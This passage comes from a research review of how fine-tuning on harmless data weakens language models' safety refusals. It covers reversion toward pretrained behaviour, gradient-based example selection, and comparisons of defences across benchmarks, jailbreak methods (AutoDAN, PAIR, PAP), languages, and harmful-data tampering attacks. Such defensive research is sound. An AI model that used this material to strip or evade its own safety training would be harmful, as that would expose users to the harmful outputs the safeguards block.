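In the example, g is (0, −1) at the start. With h = 0.1, the second gradient is (−0.02, −1), and the difference divided by 0.1 is (−0.2, 0), which is correct. A trainer could compare this estimate with a set of safety gradients. If the coupling predicted better than the initial overlap which benign datasets damage refusals, that would be much stronger support for the theory.

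### Overlap from the first step

Other work suggests that the overlap often exists from the start. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study "fine-tuning spillover", in which training on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour. For a least-squares objective, they prove a lower bound on spillover that depends on the overlap between tangent spaces. Here, a tangent space is roughly the set of weight directions that change a model's outputs on a given group of inputs.

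Let a be the gradient of the model's output on one training example, and b the gradient of its output on one test prompt. To first order, the smallest update that raises the training output by 1 is a/‖a‖², and it changes the test output by a·b/‖a‖². If a and b have the same length and a cosine of 0.3, the test output changes by 0.3. This calculation involves no curvature, and a smaller update reduces the intended change and the change in the test output in the same proportion.

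*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that the overlap comes from a model's training history. It hypothesises that because alignment is much shorter than pretraining, it moves a model only slightly from the behaviour that pretraining established. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, would then tend to move the model back.

To test this, the team defined a reversion direction, v_rev, from the training history and compared it with the change produced by fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. The squared cosine is the share of the change's squared length that lay along v_rev, and it rose from about 18% to 42%.

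However, the direction and the change were both measured in the model's activations, so these numbers do not give the angle between updates in weight space. If the activations are a fair guide to the weights, the large cosine after a single update suggests immediate overlap more than a path that starts out orthogonal. The later increase is consistent with a path that bends, but it could have other explanations.

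Blocking movement along v_rev reduced harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. This is better evidence than a cosine alone because it suggests that movement along v_rev causes some of the damage. But the intervention also changed the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21, so the model moved somewhat in the opposite direction, which may have contributed to the improvement. Movement in other directions could also account for some of the remaining harmfulness.

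All 24 cosines the team measured were above the 99th percentile for random directions, but that percentile was calculated by assuming that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated changes could easily have a cosine well above that level. Comparing v_rev with directions from other kinds of training would be a stricter test. The team don't claim that v_rev is the only direction that matters for safety.

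Bach and colleagues looked for reversion in the weights themselves, defining its direction as the pretrained weights minus the aligned weights. Cosines over whole models were close to zero, so they kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the model. In one attention matrix of Qwen-2.5-7B's last layer, the cosine was 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate gradients. In another matrix, the corresponding cosines were 0.276 and 0.244. The middle layers showed no effect in either Qwen or Llama.

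Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a gradient that points towards the pretrained model produces a step away from it. Bach and colleagues describe a positive cosine as support for reversion, which makes sense only if they first reversed the gradient's sign. They call the analysis preliminary, and their selection method doesn't depend on it.

Their measurements of behaviour fit reversion better. They fine-tuned on different selections of Dolly examples and calculated the KL divergence from each resulting model to the pretrained and aligned models:

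| Examples used | Qwen: to pretrained | Qwen: to aligned | Llama: to pretrained | Llama: to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Examples with larger gradients are expected to move a model further from its aligned starting point. They also moved it closer to the pretrained model, which a larger change in an arbitrary direction would not normally do. Llama still stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so "reversion" here means a partial movement back toward the pretrained model.

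### Alignment dynamics

A theory of how reversion happens comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They follow the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and split the change in that probability into two parts, a "rebound force" and a "driving force". In the simplest case, where the model chooses one answer from a list and trains on the same prompt, the change is proportional to:

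```
q (1 − q) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −q × (sum of a²) + (1 − q) × (sum of b²)
drive   = (average a on the training answers) − (average b on the training answers)
```

Here q is the probability of an aligned answer, a is the probability of a particular answer given that the answer is aligned, and b is the probability of a particular answer given that the answer is not aligned. The sum of a² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it divides its refusals equally among ten wordings.

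Suppose q is 90% and the unaligned answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. With one fixed refusal, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With ten equally likely refusals, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The theory therefore predicts that a model aligned on varied refusals will lose them more slowly.

The drive and the rebound are two parts of the ordinary training gradient. Calling the rebound a "force" doesn't mean that the model tends to go back on its own. If the training answers have the same distribution as the model's own answers, the drive exactly cancels the rebound and nothing changes on average. In the full theory, both parts also depend on how much a step on one prompt changes the answer to another, so there would be no rebound if the user's data had no effect on the model's answers to harmful prompts.

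To test the prediction about variety, Huang and colleagues trained the base models of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions, then aligned them on one of four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or ordinary Alpaca data. Models aligned on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the team compared them from the same level of safety.

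This agrees with the prediction but doesn't show that the rebound is the cause, because a model that learned one template may also have learned a shallower rule about when to refuse. Huang and colleagues say they can't measure the two forces directly in a large model, and they describe their experiments as consistency checks.

Another of their experiments bears on whether behaviour reveals a model's position in weight space. They trained models towards a behaviour, used further training to bring their scores back to about the original level, and then trained them towards the behaviour again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This happened for safety, positive and negative sentiment, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.

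Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore differ in how easily further training changes them, which is a reason to examine weights as well as behaviour. For the same reason, a model repaired after harmful training may need only a few harmful examples to become unsafe again.

The theory assumes that the pattern of influence between prompts stays roughly stable during training, and Huang and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning on limited data. Springer and colleagues instead emphasize how the geometry changes during training. Both accounts could be true, because a loss can be curved even if the pattern of influence is stable. But if that pattern barely changes over a typical run, a trainer could probably go longer before updating a set of protected directions.

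### Selecting training examples by gradient

If some examples pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour more than others, a trainer could leave those examples out instead of constraining the weights. Bach and colleagues do this within each batch:

1. Compute the loss on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average. This keeps about 68% of them.
2. Compute the length of the gradient for each remaining example.
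3. Train on the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

The method needs no safety data and no unaligned model, but it adds 51% to the computation. The team compared it with several alternatives while fine-tuning with LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. O-LoRA, one of the alternatives, keeps the updates for successive tasks orthogonal to one another. These are average attack success rates on AdvBench over the four stages:

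| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random 20% of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Training on a random fifth of the examples made the models safer, presumably because it changed them less. Choosing examples with moderate gradients helped considerably more, so using less data doesn't explain all of the improvement. Average task scores with moderate gradients were 60.9%, 46.4% and 58.1%, compared with 59.1%, 46.5% and 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate gradients.

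The advantage also held on HarmBench, which includes jailbreaks. The Llama model's rate there was 5.0% with moderate gradients, 10.0% with O-LoRA and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. With EWC it was 31.0%, slightly worse than with no defence.

It is less clear why gradient length works. Bach and colleagues argue that the examples' content matters, not just the step size, because clipping long gradients reduced Qwen-2.5's ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients before each step, so clipping has little effect on how far the weights move. This result is therefore weak evidence about step size.

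The description of the high-gradient examples suggests a simpler explanation. Many came from classification and short question-answering tasks, where the aligned model would write a long reply but the training answer is only a few words. Such examples train the model to drop its usual style, and perhaps its usual way of refusing. A short answer also has fewer tokens to average over, which tends to make its gradient larger. Selecting examples by answer length would be an informative comparison, and it would take little compute because it needs no gradients.

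Similarity to other data may also be a useful criterion. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that guardrails weaken more when the user's data resemble the data used for safety alignment, and that low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group as evidence that similarity predicts damage poorly, so the question is not settled. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find training examples whose features lie close to toxic ones. Removing those examples reduced emergent misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing random examples and also more than removing examples chosen by a language model.

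## How the methods compare on the same tests

Most results so far come from teams testing their own method against a few others, and each team used different data and scoring. The most detailed test under common conditions is a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026. They also designed WSR-Tune, one of the methods tested, so the comparison is not independent.

### The WSR-Tune benchmark

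The comparison covers six aligned models with 3 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all fine-tuned on harmless data only. Four trained on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and the two Llama-3 models trained on MATH, a harder set. Llama-2-7B-Chat also trained separately on medical questions, science questions and news topics.

They then gave each model the harmful requests from AdvBench in four forms:

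- Direct prompts state the request as it is.
- AutoDAN searches automatically for added text that gets the model to comply.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, in response to the target's answers.
- PAP rephrases the request using techniques of persuasion.

The team scored answers by their opening phrases, and the average ASR gives the four forms equal weight. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after GSM8K training:

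| Method | Average ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| RESTA | 10.56% | 36.92% |
| AsFT | 5.27% | 19.71% |
| Safe Delta | 5.57% | 19.79% |
| SN-Tune | 27.18% | 38.99% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.90% | 38.99% |

WSR-Tune has the best combination by a wide margin. It cut the ASR by two-thirds and cost about two points of accuracy.

The SN-Tune results look wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 54.35% after SN-Tune and 9.28% after ordinary fine-tuning, but protecting a few neurons should not make attacks succeed almost six times as often. SN-Tune may have started from a less safe version of the model. The experimental settings include a separate safety-tuning stage, and the ASR after ordinary fine-tuning changed with the safety dataset, so the model used for ordinary fine-tuning had apparently received extra safety training first.

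### Low ASR from learning little

AsFT and Safe Delta have the lowest ASRs in the table, but less than half the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues do not report accuracy before fine-tuning. In the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, the aligned Llama-2-7B model scored 20% on GSM8K without any training on it. If Kim and colleagues' model started at a similar accuracy, fine-tuning with AsFT or Safe Delta barely improved it. Lisa did even worse, with an accuracy of 14.40% and an ASR of 9.95%.

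AsFT's own paper reported no such loss, but its models were trained on only 1,000 examples. Ordinary LoRA learned little from so few (23.8%, compared with 36.16% in the newer benchmark), so there was little learning for a penalty to reduce.

The type of fine-tuning can matter more than the defence. After training on MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had these scores:

| Method | Average ASR | Accuracy |
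|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 9.28% | 12.12% |
| Safe Delta | 4.55% | 1.18% |
| WSR-Tune | 5.62% | 13.70% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.82% | 25.30% |
| LoRA version of WSR-Tune | 4.18% | 24.00% |

LoRA with no protection was almost as safe as WSR-Tune and nearly twice as accurate. For this model, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA would help far more than adding WSR-Tune to full fine-tuning.

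### Rankings change with the model

After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had an ASR of only 3.62%, so the defences had little to reduce. WSR-Tune lowered it to 2.68% and RESTA to 1.82%. No direct or AutoDAN attack succeeded even without a defence. On the PAIR prompts, ordinary fine-tuning and WSR-Tune differed by about five answers out of 520.

AsFT shows how much results can vary. It trains with LoRA, so ordinary LoRA is the natural comparison:

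| Model | Task | LoRA: ASR | AsFT: ASR | LoRA: accuracy | AsFT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 25.86% | 5.27% | 36.16% | 19.71% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | GSM8K | 21.59% | 0.86% | 48.60% | 28.43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 8.23% | 7.11% | 24.80% | 7.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 5.82% | 3.36% | 25.30% | 5.66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 3.11% | 3.72% | 71.19% | 71.57% |
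| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 12.92% | 4.77% | 70.74% | 36.62% |

AsFT had almost no effect on Qwen but halved Gemma's accuracy. It ranked second of nine defences on Qwen and eighth on Gemma by the team's overall score. The team used the same penalty strength throughout, and that setting probably restrains some models much more than others.

The results also depend on the choice of safety data. When Kim and colleagues replaced their usual safety dataset with one based on BeaverTails, the ASR of ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 25.86% to 13.86%, while AsFT's rose from 5.27% to 19.87%. On the same model and task, AsFT thus went from preventing most of the successful attacks to doing worse than no defence. WSR-Tune's ASR barely changed (6.90% and 7.18%).

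### Adding safety to accuracy

To rank the methods, Kim and colleagues combine both measures into one score:

```
overall = (change in accuracy) − (change in ASR)
```

Both changes are relative to ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, WSR-Tune scores +11.70, RESTA +5.97 and AsFT −5.95.

This score weights a point of ASR the same as a point of accuracy, though there is no particular reason to do so. RESTA beats AsFT under equal weights, but a company that valued a point of ASR at more than about 3.3 points of accuracy would prefer AsFT. WSR-Tune's lead over AsFT is less sensitive to the weighting, since a point of ASR would have to count for about 12 points of accuracy to reverse it. The score also treats a reduction in ASR from 50% to 49% the same as one from 1% to zero.

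A bigger problem is that the team scored AsFT and Lisa, which use LoRA, against ordinary full fine-tuning. When ordinary LoRA is the baseline, AsFT's score rises from −5.95 to +4.14 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and falls from +4.15 to −0.23 on Qwen. The LoRA version of WSR-Tune still does better on Llama-2-7B-Chat, at +15.73.

The team used only one random seed, so small differences in score mean little. After training on science questions, for example, WSR-Tune scored +11.57 and SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the user's data, scored +11.56. After GSM8K training, SafeInstr scored +4.50 with keyword scoring but −0.35 when WildGuard, a separate model, judged the same answers. WSR-Tune had the highest score under both scoring methods.

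### A comparison by another team

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, built a library of defences and tested some of them under a common procedure. None of the methods discussed below is their own. They fine-tuned four models on up to five harmless kinds of data, using LoRA for one pass, and averaged the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful prompts. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they also measured each model before fine-tuning. The table gives the change in percentage points:

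| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did little damage to any of them. This is a weakness of the WSR-Tune benchmark, which relies mainly on mathematics. A method that looks adequate after GSM8K training may face a much harder test after training on general instructions or code.

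In *SafeTune*, AsFT and Lisa were among several methods that barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. These methods also did not transfer between model families, with refusal rates of at most 22%. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found both methods very restrictive on most models. The training settings could explain the difference. *SafeTune* used a fifteenth of the learning rate that Kim and colleagues used for LoRA, and trained for one pass instead of three. AsFT's penalty depends on the square of the update, so it has little effect on small updates. If the settings do explain the difference, each setup needs its own penalty strength, and neither comparison shows how well AsFT can do.

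Some other methods did much better. After legal training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 51.9% of harmful prompts. Adding a safety vector raised this to 72.8%, and gradient surgery, which removes conflicts with a safety gradient during training, raised it to 93.6%. The model had refused only 80.3% before fine-tuning, so gradient surgery must have added safety training as well as preserving what was there. Seth and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. All their figures come from single runs, and they do not rank methods by small differences.

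Results also differed sharply across the seven prompt sets. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts but only 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. This gap may come mainly from the scoring rather than the prompts, because the team used a trained classifier for HarmBench but searched for opening refusal phrases for AdvBench. The phrase search would miss refusals worded differently. Kim and colleagues' main results also depend on searching for opening phrases in responses to AdvBench prompts.

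### Results change with the language

Both comparisons used English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on these examples, with three random seeds for each language. They then measured compliance with 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language of the training data. They evaluated 357 models in total, including versions trained with different settings.

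These are the compliance rates for the smallest model in each family:

| Model | Training language | English prompts: before | After | Prompts in training language: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
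| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | 83.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Hindi training made the Llama model comply more in English and less in Hindi. The Qwen model seems to have become safer, but it also complied less with harmless requests, so it may just have become worse at answering.

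Testing only in English can make a model seem safer when it has become less safe in another language. Training the four-billion-weight Gemma model on English hardly changed how many harmful English prompts it complied with, and training it on other languages generally lowered that number. But after training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before.

Some methods use harmful prompts to find the directions or neurons they protect. These prompts are usually in English, and the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues found differed between languages, so the protection may not extend to other languages. The WSR-Tune benchmark does not test whether English safety examples protect refusals in Portuguese.

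How far a model's activations shifted was a poor guide to how much safety it lost. Hawkins and colleagues measured the change in the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In five of the six models, English training caused the largest change, yet often left compliance in English closest to its original level. In the two Llama models, smaller changes went with larger increases in compliance. Hawkins and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions before measuring distance, so they may have missed relevant changes.

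In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then used an automatic judge, which they checked against people, to flag answers to harmful prompts. The share of answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English. Removing the Korean examples from the training data made no detectable difference to the rise.

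Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read the answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. The judge also flagged answers to harmless Korean prompts 5.5 percentage points more often after fine-tuning. Its scores probably partly reflected a change in style, which could distort any comparison that relies on a single automatic judge.

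As a control, the same experiments applied two random updates, each as large as the real one in every part of the model. These changed the flagged rate in Korean by only +0.3 and −0.3 points, compared with +14.1 for the real update. The damage therefore came from the direction of training, as the safety basin argument predicts. Shrinking the real update to a quarter of its size still left an average rise of 4.0 points, about a third of the full rise. The simple quadratic model of merging predicts only 6% of the full rise, though at this size the judge's reaction to style could account for much of the 4.0 points.

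Nikkumbh and colleagues also compared two defences, and a simple use of safety data again competed well with a geometric method. Gradient surgery, the geometric method, removed about two-thirds of the rise in Korean. Adding five copies of 47 of the original model's refusals to the training data removed more, but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Gaps in the shared tests

The WSR-Tune benchmark doesn't report safety before fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell how much damage there was to prevent, especially in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ordinary fine-tuning left that model with an ASR of zero on direct requests, 1% or less on AutoDAN and PAIR, and 20.15% on PAP. If PAP succeeded equally often on the original model, fine-tuning had done no harm, and a method that lowered the PAP figure was adding safety instead of preserving it. The benchmark also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests,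 so it can't show whether a method lowers ASR by refusing too much.

Kim and colleagues list one setting for each rival method in their main comparison, which gives only one point on each method's trade-off between safety and accuracy. Results can vary widely with the setting. In *SafeTune*, a Llama-3.2-3B model trained on medical consultations refused 57.5% of HarmBench prompts. Adding a safety vector at a fifth of its full strength raised this to 72.0%, while adding it at full strength in a separate run lowered refusals to 13.5% and accuracy on medical questions to 20.7%. When each method was tuned separately, SafeMERGE also reached 72.0% and had the highest medical accuracy, while RESTA reached 60.0%. A fairer comparison would search equally over settings for each method, then compare accuracy at the same attack success rate (ASR).

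Neither comparison covers training on harmful data, which is a much harder test. *RefusalGuard* tests models after training on ten harmful examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the most damaging settings for each attack on each of 21 open models, while limiting the loss of general ability to 10%. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Those defences were in place before the attack and did not constrain the training, so the result does not rule out protection by a company that controls the training. It does show that a test at one fixed setting is weak evidence of how a model would withstand a determined attacker.

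The two comparisons also leave out long and repeated training. Kim and colleagues made three passes through one dataset, and Seth and colleagues made a single pass. In the SafeAnchor experiments, most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning appeared only after the model had been trained on several domains, so a method could do well in either comparison and still fail to preserve safety for a customer who retrains a model every month.

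Refusal rates can also miss harm that matters for a particular use. After Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to test fair lending, the share of answers that showed bias, for example by justifying a decision by the applicant's sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the weights raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above its original level, but 91.7% of the fair-lending answers still showed bias.

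Finally, the models tested are small. The largest has 13 billion weights in the WSR-Tune benchmark, 8 billion in *SafeTune* and about 4 billion in the main multilingual study. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues extended their attacks to models with 32 and 70 billion weights, but the comparisons of geometric defences have not included models that large. The frontier models that companies offer for fine-tuning may behave differently, and these experiments give little basis for predicting how.
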